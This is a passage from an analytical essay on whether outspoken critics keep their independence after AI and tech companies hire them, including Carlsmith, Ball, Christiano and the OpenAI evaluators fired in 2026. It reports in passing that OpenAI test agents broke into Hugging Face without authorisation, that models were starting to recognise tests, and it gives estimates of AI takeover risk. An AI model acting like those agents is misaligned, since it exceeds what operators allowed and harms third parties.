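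The paper argues from examples and experience and doesn't measure how many people manage this. Those who gave up their cause would no longer call themselves radicals, so they are easy to overlook. The idea is also hard to apply to well-known critics. Many tempered radicals never publicly opposed their employers, so they can work quietly without losing much. A famous critic who patiently pursues small wins, unheard by anyone outside, has kept her commitment but lost her public role, and the result is closer to a withdrawn voice.

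Peiter Zatko, the hacker who nearly walked out of Microsoft's dinner, is a better example of someone whose whole identity survived, or at least returned. In 1998 he and other members of L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in half an hour. He then worked professionally for two decades, including at the Pentagon's research agency and Google, and became Twitter's head of security in 2020. Twitter fired him in January 2022. That summer he filed a whistleblower complaint alleging serious security failures, and in September he testified before the Senate again, this time about the allegations. Twitter said that it had fired him for poor performance and that his complaint was full of inaccuracies.

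Whoever was right about Twitter, an observer in 2015 might have classed Zatko as a case of recasting and would have had to revise that seven years later. His complaint came after he lost the job, so it is weaker evidence of how he acted as an employee, though it said he had first raised the problems internally. A critic's long quiet period can therefore mean several things, including that nothing has yet happened that she thinks is worth a public fight.

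### Facebook's privacy hires

In early 2019, after a year of privacy scandals, Facebook hired three people from groups that had campaigned against it. Nate Cardozo, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, became privacy policy manager for WhatsApp, Facebook's encrypted messaging service. Robyn Greene came from New America's Open Technology Institute and Nathan White from Access Now. Cardozo had written in 2015 that Facebook's business model depended on people's confusion and apathy about privacy. When he announced his move, he said he had been skeptical too, but that the team knew exactly how he felt about privacy and encrypted messaging and wanted him anyway. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who knew all three, called them ethical and hoped they would continue their good work from inside.

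Cardozo's most visible early intervention came that August, after Schneier had repeated a report that Facebook planned to scan WhatsApp messages on users' phones before encrypting them. Schneier withdrew the claim after finding very little evidence for the report. WhatsApp's denial had first appeared as a comment on an internet forum, and Cardozo assured Schneier that it came from the head of WhatsApp. The episode fits more than one outcome. Cardozo was correcting a false story about a subject he cared about, as he might have done at his old job. He was also lending his employer the trust that another critic had in him, which is one benefit a company hopes for when it hires someone like him.

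Over the next few years, WhatsApp mostly did what a privacy advocate would want on encryption. It sued the spyware maker NSO Group in 2019, went to court in 2021 against Indian rules that would have required it to trace messages, and introduced encrypted backups later that year. Cardozo may have contributed to some of this, but the company had strong reasons of its own, and it had been encrypting messages by default since 2016. So we can't tell from these decisions how much influence he had.

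They also can't show whether he was still a critic, because he and the company agreed on this subject. Much of his earlier work had opposed government surveillance, and he could continue it at WhatsApp with far more resources. The job instead put his criticism of Facebook's business model at risk. In January 2021 WhatsApp told users to accept new terms that covered, among other things, how businesses using the service could handle their chats through Facebook. Many people took this to mean more data for Facebook's advertising, and millions tried rival apps. An outside critic with Cardozo's views would have found much to criticize. As an employee he may have argued against the terms, helped to improve them or thought the alarm was mistaken, and the public record doesn't show which.

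It seems safe to say only that Cardozo's job at Facebook confirmed his identity as a defender of encryption and took away his role as an independent judge of the company. Whether his identity changed further or he only stopped criticizing Facebook in public depends on what he said in meetings about advertising and data sharing. The same is true of Greene and White, who also joined the privacy policy staff of a company they had pressed from outside.

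## The terms on which AI labs have hired outspoken outsiders

Readers can more easily tell whether a job has quieted a critic if she wrote down beforehand what she thought of the company and what it would let her say. Three people who took up roles at frontier labs published much of this. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the dangers of AI, joined Anthropic in November 2025. Dean Ball, a policy writer, announced his move to OpenAI in June 2026. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, who had led safety research at OpenAI years before, joined the board of the nonprofit that controls it.

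### What they thought of the labs

Carlsmith had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, where he led a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how much harm it might do. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the probability that the technology would destroy humanity's entire future in double digits. He thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His new job at Anthropic was to help design the constitution for its AI model, Claude. The constitution describes the character and behavior that the company wants Claude to have.

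Carlsmith's post gave reasons for joining Anthropic as well as reasons against. One reader called it a full justification for not working at Anthropic, by someone who had decided to work there, which is a little unfair. Carlsmith thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, because it was unusually likely to do useful things like sharing evidence of danger and supporting the right regulation. He also thought a safety researcher could do good at a company that did harm overall. But he was less sure of Anthropic's value than he wanted to be, and he was wary of any argument that relied on the company doing the right thing when that would be very expensive.

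Ball is a milder critic. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* describes him as a vocal critic of the AI industry and the government. He had advised the Trump White House on AI policy, then moved to a think tank and wrote a newsletter, Hyperdimensional. At OpenAI he leads Strategic Futures, a small new team that works on legislative proposals and the company's own governance. He announced the move in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, writing that he took the job because he and OpenAI's leaders shared many objectives and values.

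Christiano's view of the industry was closer to Carlsmith's. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned that people might irreversibly lose control of AI "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it did what the situation required.

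Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. His real power comes from his seat on the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI and has the formal authority to halt a model's release.

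### Who can read the drafts

All three kept some freedom to speak, but on different terms.

| | Carlsmith | Ball | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Helps design Claude's constitution | Leads a policy team | Foundation director, on its safety committee |
| Who reviews his writing | Anthropic, if it is about his work there | Nobody, for his newsletter, X account and book | Speaks as a private citizen |
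| What he keeps confidential | Anthropic's confidential information | Some litigation, future products, company plans | The board's views |
| Financial tie | Employee who plans to accept shares | Employee | No shares |
| Reason to leave | Too little freedom to write, or deciding the job was a mistake | None stated, but he required independence before accepting | Implied: OpenAI not rising to the occasion |

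Carlsmith negotiated his terms before he started, because he worried that a job at a lab would restrict or distort what he told the public. Anthropic has to approve anything he publishes specifically about his work there. He can write what he likes on every other subject, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also agreed to keep the communications team informally updated about what he plans to write on AI.

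Ball appears to have more freedom. Nobody at OpenAI can approve or edit his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, his posts on X or the book he had already arranged to publish. He told the newsletter's readers that he could publicly disagree with OpenAI and its leaders, and that he could not have taken the job otherwise. He cannot discuss future product releases or other confidential plans, and he may be legally barred from discussing some litigation.

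In some cases, though, Ball and Carlsmith could both state a general concern but not freely disclose the example that made it urgent. Suppose Carlsmith became convinced that a passage in the constitution would make Claude dangerous, and his colleagues disagreed. He could publish an essay on the danger of such passages, but he would need Anthropic's permission to say that Claude's constitution contained one and that he had argued against it. If Ball thought a planned product was unsafe, he could write about the danger of similar products but could not reveal that OpenAI was about to release one.

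Carlsmith and Ball both joined AI labs partly to learn things that outsiders can't. Carlsmith had written about AI development from a distance and wanted more direct contact with it. Ball thought his ideas about how labs should govern themselves would stay "hopelessly abstract" until he worked inside one. Much of what they learn will presumably be confidential. If so, they will be better able to judge the labs, but readers will see less of the evidence behind their judgments and will have to take more on trust from people the labs now employ.

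Carlsmith showed his post to Anthropic's communications staff before he published it, and the published version still contained his estimate that AI could well destroy humanity, which counts in Anthropic's favor. But a company may tolerate a new employee's views on human extinction more easily than one sentence about a flaw in next month's release, because many people in the field already hold such views, while the sentence could delay a product.

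### Shares and reasons to leave

Carlsmith wrote that he would try to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. A reader objected that someone whose work might lead him to conclude that Claude was unsafe shouldn't stand to lose a huge sum by saying so. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but planned to accept the shares for now, citing the money he could give away, his own security, his family and the possibility of having children. He said he might give up the shares later if his role or his view of the downsides changed.

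In the same discussion, an Anthropic employee who holds shares said that they hardly affected his judgment. He thought his friends at work, his stable high-status job and his reluctance to hurt people's feelings biased him much more. Another reader pointed out that people are not very good at knowing what influences them, so his claim about the shares is weak evidence. The other biases he listed are more believable because he had no obvious reason to admit to them, and refusing shares would not reduce any of them.

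Carlsmith also said what would make him leave. If he found that he couldn't do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wanted to do, he would treat that as a strong reason to go. If he decided that working at Anthropic was a mistake, he hoped to admit it and leave. (He thought it more likely that he would leave for better work elsewhere.)

These commitments are useful, but the first depends on whether he can write what he wants, and the job could change what he wants to write. If he gradually lost interest in writing about his company's faults, he would never find that the company had stopped him. He would meet his own test every year while writing less and less of what his old readers valued.

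Carlsmith saw a more general form of this problem. He described people as "epistemically permeable", meaning that they absorb the beliefs of those around them, and thought a lab might be something of an echo chamber. As precautions, he published his main views before joining and planned to stay in touch with people with a variety of opinions about AI. But he refused to promise that what he learned would not bring him closer to the views of other Anthropic staff.

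He was right to refuse, since promising never to agree with his colleagues would have meant promising to ignore some of the evidence. But if he does come to agree with them, his readers will have to work out why. He also said he wouldn't feel obliged to defend Anthropic or to speak out whenever he disagreed with it, so readers can't infer from his silence on a decision that he approves of it or that anyone has silenced him.

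Ball set a condition for accepting the job but did not say what would make him leave, which matters if the terms tighten later. A person can turn down an offer fairly easily before starting. After two years, with a team that depends on him, he might well accept a restriction he would have refused at the beginning, particularly if it covers only one sensitive subject.

### Praise for disagreement

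OpenAI's public welcome to Ball sounds a lot like investiture. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer and Ball's new boss, told Axios, "We won't always agree on everything, which is a good thing." He said OpenAI would be better for having Ball "pressure-test and shape our thinking". Kwon confirmed one part of Ball's prior identity by praising his habit of disagreeing, and he gave that habit a use at OpenAI.

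The use Kwon described is internal, however. A critic who pressure-tests a company's thinking helps it think better, but he can do so without anyone outside hearing his objections. If OpenAI wanted only this, Ball's job could easily become assigned dissent. His freedom to publish makes the arrangement more than that, but Kwon's statement doesn't mention it.

Kwon was also talking to a reporter about someone who had not yet started. His remark is good evidence of what OpenAI promised Ball, but not of how it would treat him. OpenAI also risked fairly little by making the promise, because Ball had told his readers that he did not expect to diverge starkly from the company's positions.

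The OpenAI Foundation welcomed Christiano even though he said publicly as he joined that OpenAI was not on track. The Foundation called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate, and said its governance was stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. It thereby affirmed his conclusions, or at least his right to reach them, as well as his skills. A nonprofit board can say such things more comfortably than a manager can, because its job is to oversee the company.

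Ball also wrote, without anyone at OpenAI asking him to, that he has always tried to fit his public tone to his job. He was unusually frank by Washington standards when he worked in the White House, but he still wrote quite differently there than he did at a think tank afterward. He expected to find the right tone for OpenAI over time, and stressed that he would make every decision himself.

He meant this as reassurance, and it does rule out an editor. But it also fairly describes how Ibarra's bankers acquired a new professional manner, by trying things out and keeping what worked. Suppose Ball would once have called a lab's lobbying position cowardly and now calls it incomplete. People who have read him for years may understand that he means the same thing, but a legislator's assistant reading him for the first time will think he has a small reservation. No written guarantee of independence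 can prevent this, because nobody at OpenAI has done anything to him.

### A former employee returns as a director

Christiano doesn't fit the theory of onboarding very well. He led OpenAI's alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He is hardly a newcomer, and OpenAI is part of his prior identity. As a director, his job is to judge the company, as critics already do, and he has no manager to please. He also probably spends much less time among OpenAI's staff than an employee would.

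The appointment gave Christiano formal power over OpenAI but reduced his outside role. He was also a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he had worked on evaluating frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would recuse himself at the center from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other labs' models.

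When Christiano posted his statement on an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, some readers objected strongly. One, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, wrote that this affiliation had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to behave with low integrity. He interpreted the board seat as a commitment not to discuss AI companies honestly, and resigned from a research community in which he thought Christiano's ideas were the biggest influence. Another reader thought it reasonable for some people to give up speaking freely in public so that they could argue for good sense inside a government or a company, as long as others stayed independent.

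The most specific objection concerned an agreement OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign, which barred them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives. Willison (2024) reproduces a summary by the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the document. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it, and people who refused to sign could lose all the shares they had earned, which might be worth millions of dollars.

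After Piper's reporting, OpenAI released some former employees from the ban. Outsiders still couldn't tell who was free to speak, because anyone still bound by the agreement was also forbidden to mention it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed that former employees who were free to speak say so publicly, so that readers could draw their own conclusions about the rest. It also listed former staff who had gone into AI policy or safety evaluation, including Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute. The worry was that someone whose opinion of OpenAI's models mattered to the government might have promised never to criticize them.

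Two years later, a forum reader asked whether Christiano had ever addressed this. The reader was inclined to trust him to resign and explain himself if the board role went wrong. Christiano answered that he had signed the standard agreement and had not discussed it publicly, and he gave a timeline and his own analysis of how that had happened. He said he had held no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and still held none. He also disagreed with one critic about what the agreement meant legally and in practice. The reader found his explanation pretty reasonable.

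He owned no shares that OpenAI could have threatened to take away, which removes the most obvious reason to suspect him. But that doesn't fully answer the objection that people relied on his judgment of AI companies without knowing about the agreement. His silence about it is a small piece of evidence that he might not tell the public about a problem inside OpenAI.

Readers also argued about his tone, which they understood him to have softened now that he was a director. One found this darkly funny, because newspapers had just run front-page reports that AI agents had committed crimes. Another thought it helpful that he had mentioned it, because readers could then estimate what he would otherwise have written. A third said the statement was starker than his earlier writing, and suggested that the role might be softening his language less than the growing danger was hardening it.

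The third reader's point applies to any comparison of a critic's words before and after a job. If the facts have changed in the meantime, an unchanged tone might mean that the job had no effect, or that it offset the change in tone the new facts would have caused.

### Ball and Carlsmith after entry

Shortly before he started at OpenAI, Ball wrote that making superintelligence was "a profoundly political act" and that no company could shake the foundation of state sovereignty while staying above politics. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* quotes the passage. His example was Mythos, a model made by his soon-to-be competitor Anthropic, but the argument applies to any frontier lab.

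In August 2026 Ball opened his team's blog on OpenAI's website with *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026). He argued that the largest long-run risk from AI was concentration of power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, he wrote, but a state with automated forces and data centers to tax might not need their cooperation. He also said that no company or oligopoly should control the economy or the basic architecture of society. According to a disclaimer at the top, the post reflects his own views and not necessarily those of OpenAI or its other employees.

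In both pieces, one from before he joined OpenAI and one from after, he treats AI developers as a political power that others have to keep in check. But OpenAI could accept every sentence of the August post without changing anything it does. Almost everyone agrees that no company should control the economy; people disagree about which companies are getting close and what should happen to them. One of his principles, that collective action on AI risks should be as narrow and modest as possible, would suit most companies that expect regulation, though as a former Trump adviser he may well have believed it long before OpenAI employed him.

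In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Ball cited the incident on OpenAI's own website as evidence that agents can act in ways their operators neither expected nor authorized. He deserves some credit for this, since his essay was about Madison and Hume and nobody would have noticed if he had left the incident out. However, he wrote only of "operators" and did not mention that the operator was OpenAI. Most of his readers surely knew, but an outside critic would probably have named the company.

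After joining, Ball also wrote that "with even moderate prudence, things will probably go extraordinarily well". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, disagreed in Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, saying that good odds would take much more than moderate prudence and that things could easily go badly even if people did almost everything right. Ball's optimism is convenient for his employer, but this doesn't show that his employer caused it. Showing that would require a clearly gloomier forecast on the same question from before he took the job.

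The test of Ball's independence is his newsletter, where OpenAI has promised not to interfere. An article urging Congress to pass a bill that OpenAI was lobbying against would be much stronger evidence of independence than general warnings about labs, especially if he wrote it before the vote.

Carlsmith made the same test easier for his own readers by listing his disagreements with Anthropic in advance. He thought he was substantially more worried about AI with the wrong goals than the typical person there, including its leaders. He suspected he would push harder for regulation and speak more openly about the danger of losing control. He said it was bad that Anthropic had used secret non-disparagement agreements, a practice it had since ended. He also thought a time might come when Anthropic should unilaterally drop out of the race to build advanced AI, and he wished he were more confident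 that it would.

Readers can compare his later essays with this list. It would mean little if he repeated his double-digit estimate, since Anthropic had seen it before he arrived. It would mean more if he named a law that Anthropic should support but didn't, or described the circumstances in which it ought to drop out, which one reader asked him about at the time. He did not sign a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. When a reader asked why, he said he supported the right kind of global ban but had doubts about the statement's requirement of strong public support. Working at a lab did not prevent people from signing, since several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so.

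### Christiano's estimates

Christiano quantified his fears when he joined the board in September and again two months later. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto organized by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano began with what he called his most important sentence, that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The podcaster Patel (2026) then asked him in *Paul Christiano* to estimate the risk over the coming year.

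| When | What he estimated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| September, statement | Loss of control within a year | 4% |
| September, statement | Loss of control within three years | 15% |
| November, lectures | Takeover within three years, if development is as fast as possible | About 50% |
| November, lectures | Within a year, AI kills or enslaves people or otherwise ends normal life for them | Maybe 20% |
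| November, podcast | Takeover within a year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |

The last column does not show that his fear multiplied, because its figures are not all comparable. The 50% assumes that nobody slows down. The 20%, which Wilkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, includes collateral damage and so covers more than a takeover. Only the 4% and the 10% describe roughly the same event over the same period, and even these may be closer than they look. He was choosing between 10% and 1% as rough descriptions, and 4% is closer in ratio to 10% (two and a half times as large) than to 1% (a quarter as large).

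His estimate probably rose somewhat and certainly didn't fall. Constantin (2026) reports some of his reasons in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and METR, an independent evaluator, had found that progress at Anthropic was speeding up. Someone who has changed his mind honestly should be able to point to particular evidence, as he did, and this evidence moved him further from what a company selling AI would like its directors to say.

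He also told AI companies to take the expensive step of pausing improvements to their training algorithms, because he thought their security was too weak to protect those improvements from theft. If the labs later slowed down for safety, an adversary who had stolen their methods could race ahead. He thought fixing their security would take months, possibly six to 12. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms.

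This is the clearest public disagreement that any of the three men are known to have expressed since taking up their roles on a matter that could harm the company. A lab that stopped improving its algorithms for six months while its competitors carried on could fall badly behind, and it is embarrassing for a company when a director describes its intruders as amateurs. Christiano admitted that few people shared his view. The main qualification is that he asked the whole industry to stop, which is easier on OpenAI than asking it to stop alone. He was also speaking as a private citizen. He thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but he did not say where anyone stood, so listeners couldn't tell whether he had persuaded any fellow directors.

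The reader who took Christiano's board seat as a promise not to speak honestly about AI companies seems to have been wrong, at least on this point. But Christiano has advantages that an employee lacks, including no shares to lose and no manager who can reassign his work. His case is encouraging about directors but is weaker evidence about people in Ball's or Carlsmith's position.

The board seat has made Christiano's warnings more newsworthy but has also given people a reason to doubt them. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reported the lecture under a headline that identified him as an OpenAI board member, and so did Constantin and Wilkins. A warning from inside OpenAI is bigger news than the same warning from the head of a small research nonprofit. But Wilkins thought the seat undermined the warning, and asked why Christiano wasn't ripping the wires out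 of the walls if he believed what he was saying. This overlooks Christiano's place on the committee that can stop a release, which is probably more useful than sabotage. Still, it shows that a critic who takes such a job can speak more bluntly than before and yet lose some credibility for having taken it.

### What the written freedom covers

A public promise of independence protects a hired critic from the simplest kind of censorship. If an executive asked Ball to cut a paragraph from his newsletter, that would break a promise that thousands of readers know about, and Ball could tell them. Carlsmith's terms give him similar protection on most subjects. Critics who joined companies on vague assurances that their views were welcome had no such specific promise to cite.

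The promise does not give anyone a right to reveal facts. OpenAI dismissed safety researchers in autumn 2026, and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, draws the broader lesson that labs alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. A hired critic can call his company careless in print, but if the proof is in a confidential incident report, the company can deny the charge and he can't release the report to support it.

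Neither Ball nor Carlsmith described any promise that using the freedom would not damage his position. Suppose Ball published an article supporting a bill that would make labs pay for the harm their models cause, and OpenAI opposed the bill. OpenAI would keep its word and leave the article unedited, but the lawyers working on the bill might stop inviting him to their meetings for fear of reading their arguments in his newsletter. They would have a reasonable excuse. But Ball joined to influence decisions like this one, and he would now know that publishing an article could shut him out of them. He might decide to save his next article for a more important issue.

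## Conflicts between AI companies and the academics and evaluators they hired

Several academics and evaluators have fallen out with Google or OpenAI over acts that were ordinary in their previous jobs. Universities expect researchers to publish and to answer criticism, and testing organizations expect evaluators to compare notes with one another. Similarly, if Ball published an article in favor of a bill that OpenAI opposed, he would be doing what think tanks pay people to do. In Van Maanen's terms, these habits come from a recruit's culture of orientation. At a company, the same habits can break rules about review or confidential information.

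### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru was already known for criticizing commercial AI when Google hired her in 2018. With Joy Buolamwini of MIT, she had published *Gender Shades*, which tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. The programs' error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Margaret Mitchell, a computational linguist who had come to Google from Microsoft Research, was more of an industry scientist than an outside critic. The two led Google's Ethical AI team, whose job was to study the harm AI systems could do and publish its findings.

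In the autumn of 2020 they and several coauthors, including the linguist Emily Bender at the University of Washington, submitted a paper on the dangers of very large language models to a conference. The paper argued that such models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from more web text than anyone can check, and write so fluently that readers believe the models understand what they write. Google was already using a language model in its search engine.

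Google's researchers needed internal approval to publish, and the paper got it. But in November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said reviewers got one day's notice when the rules required two weeks. He also said the paper ignored research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias.

Gebru asked who had objected and exactly what they had said. She wrote that if Google could not meet this and other conditions, she would work out a leaving date. She also emailed an internal group for women, telling colleagues to stop working on the company's diversity programs because their work made no difference. On December 2, Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, because parts of the email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says that she had not resigned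 and that Google fired her.

Dean complained that the paper left out research, as any referee might. But a journal would have sent Gebru the referees' reports and let her revise the paper, which is roughly what she asked for. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that the company had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Gebru's team said nearly half of all papers went to the reviewers with a day's notice or less. Reuters reported the same month that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" that year and had asked one paper's authors to strike a positive tone.

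So the deadline alone is unlikely to explain Google's decision. The email to colleagues is a more serious reason, since many companies would object to a manager telling staff to stop working on an official program. Google may have wanted to stop the paper and also objected separately to the email. Outside reviewers thought the paper good enough for the conference, which published it in March 2021, but that doesn't settle whether the paper was fair about efficiency.

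Mitchell publicly criticized Google's treatment of Gebru and ran a program to search her work messages for evidence about it. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. Both accounts could be true, because someone can break a rule about documents while collecting evidence of real mistreatment.

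### Economists at OpenAI

The disagreement among OpenAI's economists was quieter and is harder to judge because it did not center on one paper. The company had already had arguments over publishing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI. He told Fortune (2024) that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was considered appropriate to publish.

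The economic researchers had worked under Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI. When Brundage left in October 2024, partly because he found the limits on publishing too tight, OpenAI moved the economists to its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, according to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. In its announcement of Chatterji's appointment, OpenAI (2024) said the chief economist would lead research on AI's economic impacts and "make sure its benefits are widely distributed". These two tasks would conflict if the research found that few people were benefiting.

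Before joining the team at OpenAI, Tom Cunningham had been an assistant professor in Stockholm and then an economist and data scientist at Facebook and Twitter, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*. He therefore already knew how companies treat research, and it would be hard to attribute his complaint to an academic's surprise at working for a company. At OpenAI he helped write a large study of how people use ChatGPT.

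He left in September 2025. Wired reported in December that he had concluded it was becoming difficult to publish high-quality research. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Other people told Wired that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on AI's possible harm to the economy.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer who later welcomed Ball's disagreement, argued in an internal memo replying to the criticism that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects. His reason was that OpenAI puts AI into the world and people expect it to take responsibility for the results. A spokesperson told Wired that the team did rigorous work, including on where AI might cause disruption.

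Kwon had a reasonable point. A company whose product may put bookkeepers out of work ought to do more than count how many lose their jobs. But suppose an economist finds that wages for new bookkeepers have fallen by a tenth and doesn't know what to do about it. A university department would let her publish the number. If her employer expects her to include a solution, she may have to wait a long time to publish a number that bookkeepers could use now.

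Outsiders have less evidence here than in Gebru's case, because nobody has named a paper that OpenAI stopped. The ChatGPT study came out in the month Cunningham left, so the team could publish. It found that most use was unrelated to work, which does little harm to the company. Comparing the projects the team started with the ones it published would show whether unwelcome findings were more likely to go unpublished. Cunningham went to METR, where he has since published on whether language models have sped up discoveries in mathematics and cybersecurity.

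Zoë Hitzig, another economist at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over the introduction of advertisements in ChatGPT and gave her reasons in The New York Times. According to Harvard University, she finished her doctorate there in 2023 with research on privacy and algorithms in markets. She is also a published poet. In her two years at OpenAI, she helped guide safety policies and worked on how the company built and priced its models.

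SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that Hitzig thought people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts because they believed it had no ulterior motive. She did not object to advertising in itself. She wrote that the first ads would probably follow the company's principles, but that later ones might not, because the revenue would create strong incentives to override them. She proposed charging some customers more to subsidize others, giving outsiders binding oversight of how the company used people's data, or putting the data under an independent trust.

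Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the ads that same week in reply to mocking commercials by Anthropic. He said that ads were a way to offer AI to people who can't afford a subscription to a more advanced model, and that OpenAI would never run them in the intrusive way Anthropic depicted. This doesn't really answer Hitzig, who had accepted that ads pay for access but worried about what they would become. Her criticism drew on the subject of her doctorate, which two years at OpenAI had evidently not displaced. Anthropic soon hired her for its new institute on AI's effects on society.

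### Three evaluators dismissed in October 2026

OpenAI's best-documented conflict of this kind involves three people who had mostly worked on testing AI or studying how to make it safe. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's safety oversight groups, describes their careers. Tomek Korbak wrote a doctorate on aligning language models and then worked at Anthropic. Jasmine Wang was a policy intern at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and returned to OpenAI in 2025. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, and was one of the first people to notice that models were starting to recognize tests.

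None of the three was an outspoken opponent of the company, but all had worked in settings where people share evidence of danger across organizations. Before joining OpenAI, they had started a position paper with researchers from across the industry on chain-of-thought monitorability, meaning how well people can detect a model's intentions by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. The paper called monitorability a new and fragile opportunity.

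OpenAI put these backgrounds to use. Korbak and Balesni worked on monitorability, and Wang helped lead the writing of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. When OpenAI asked METR to investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Korbak became METR's technical contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. OpenAI's investiture extended to their outside habits as well as their skills, since Korbak's assignment was to talk to an evaluator.

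OpenAI fired all three researchers around the beginning of October. On October 1 it said they had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. Most of what is known about the disputed acts comes from the researchers themselves.

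| | What the dispute was reportedly about | The researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | He was METR's contact and tried to follow policies that were still being written |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the accidental click within minutes |
| Balesni | Work with people outside OpenAI on keeping models monitorable | Senior people knew about it, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

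Korbak said that OpenAI gave him its reason verbally, not in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

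Korbak's statement and OpenAI's denial do not strictly contradict each other. A company can ask an employee to talk to an auditor and still forbid him to send the auditor certain files, or to do it without telling the lawyers. They disagree over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while Korbak and colleagues write that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was still developing its policies during it. The messages and the policy in force on the day each was sent would help to settle this, as would knowing whether colleagues who did similar things kept their jobs.

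Outside habits explain Wang's case least well. Working at a government institute doesn't teach people to read an executive's email, and she says she opened the message by mistake. OpenAI could be right about the email and wrong about METR, or the reverse, in which case a single verdict on the three firings would be mistaken.

In the letter, the three also respond to suspicions that the company has not publicly confirmed. They deny leaking news of a supposedly less monitorable design to The Information, and say the article hurt their attempts to get companies to agree to limit such designs. They had also heard rumors about a board-level memo that someone had shared, but say nobody at OpenAI ever asked them about it.

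OpenAI cited the handling of information, as Google had when it dismissed Mitchell five years earlier. The people dismissed pointed to what they had been saying or whom they had been helping. A rule about information makes a convenient pretext because outsiders can't check whether someone broke it without seeing the information. But investigators also handle and share more sensitive material than most employees, so they have more chances to break such a rule in good faith, which makes the similarity between the two cases weaker evidence of a pretext.

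The researchers worry that their former colleagues will now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders. They asked OpenAI to say clearly how employees may do this, and to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Their evidence of fear among the staff is secondhand, since they had already left, but such fear would be understandable. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so the safest course is to send METR less.

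The groups they wrote to included the Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano had joined the month before. As a member, he can ask for the documents that the public can't see.

### A watchdog who wrote the safety reports

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the same time. He had co-founded Upturn in 2011, a Washington nonprofit that investigates how technology affects civil rights, including through predictive policing and hiring software. He later taught and did research at universities and wrote *Voices in the Code* (2022), about how surgeons, patients and officials argued in public for years over the formula used to decide who gets a donated kidney.

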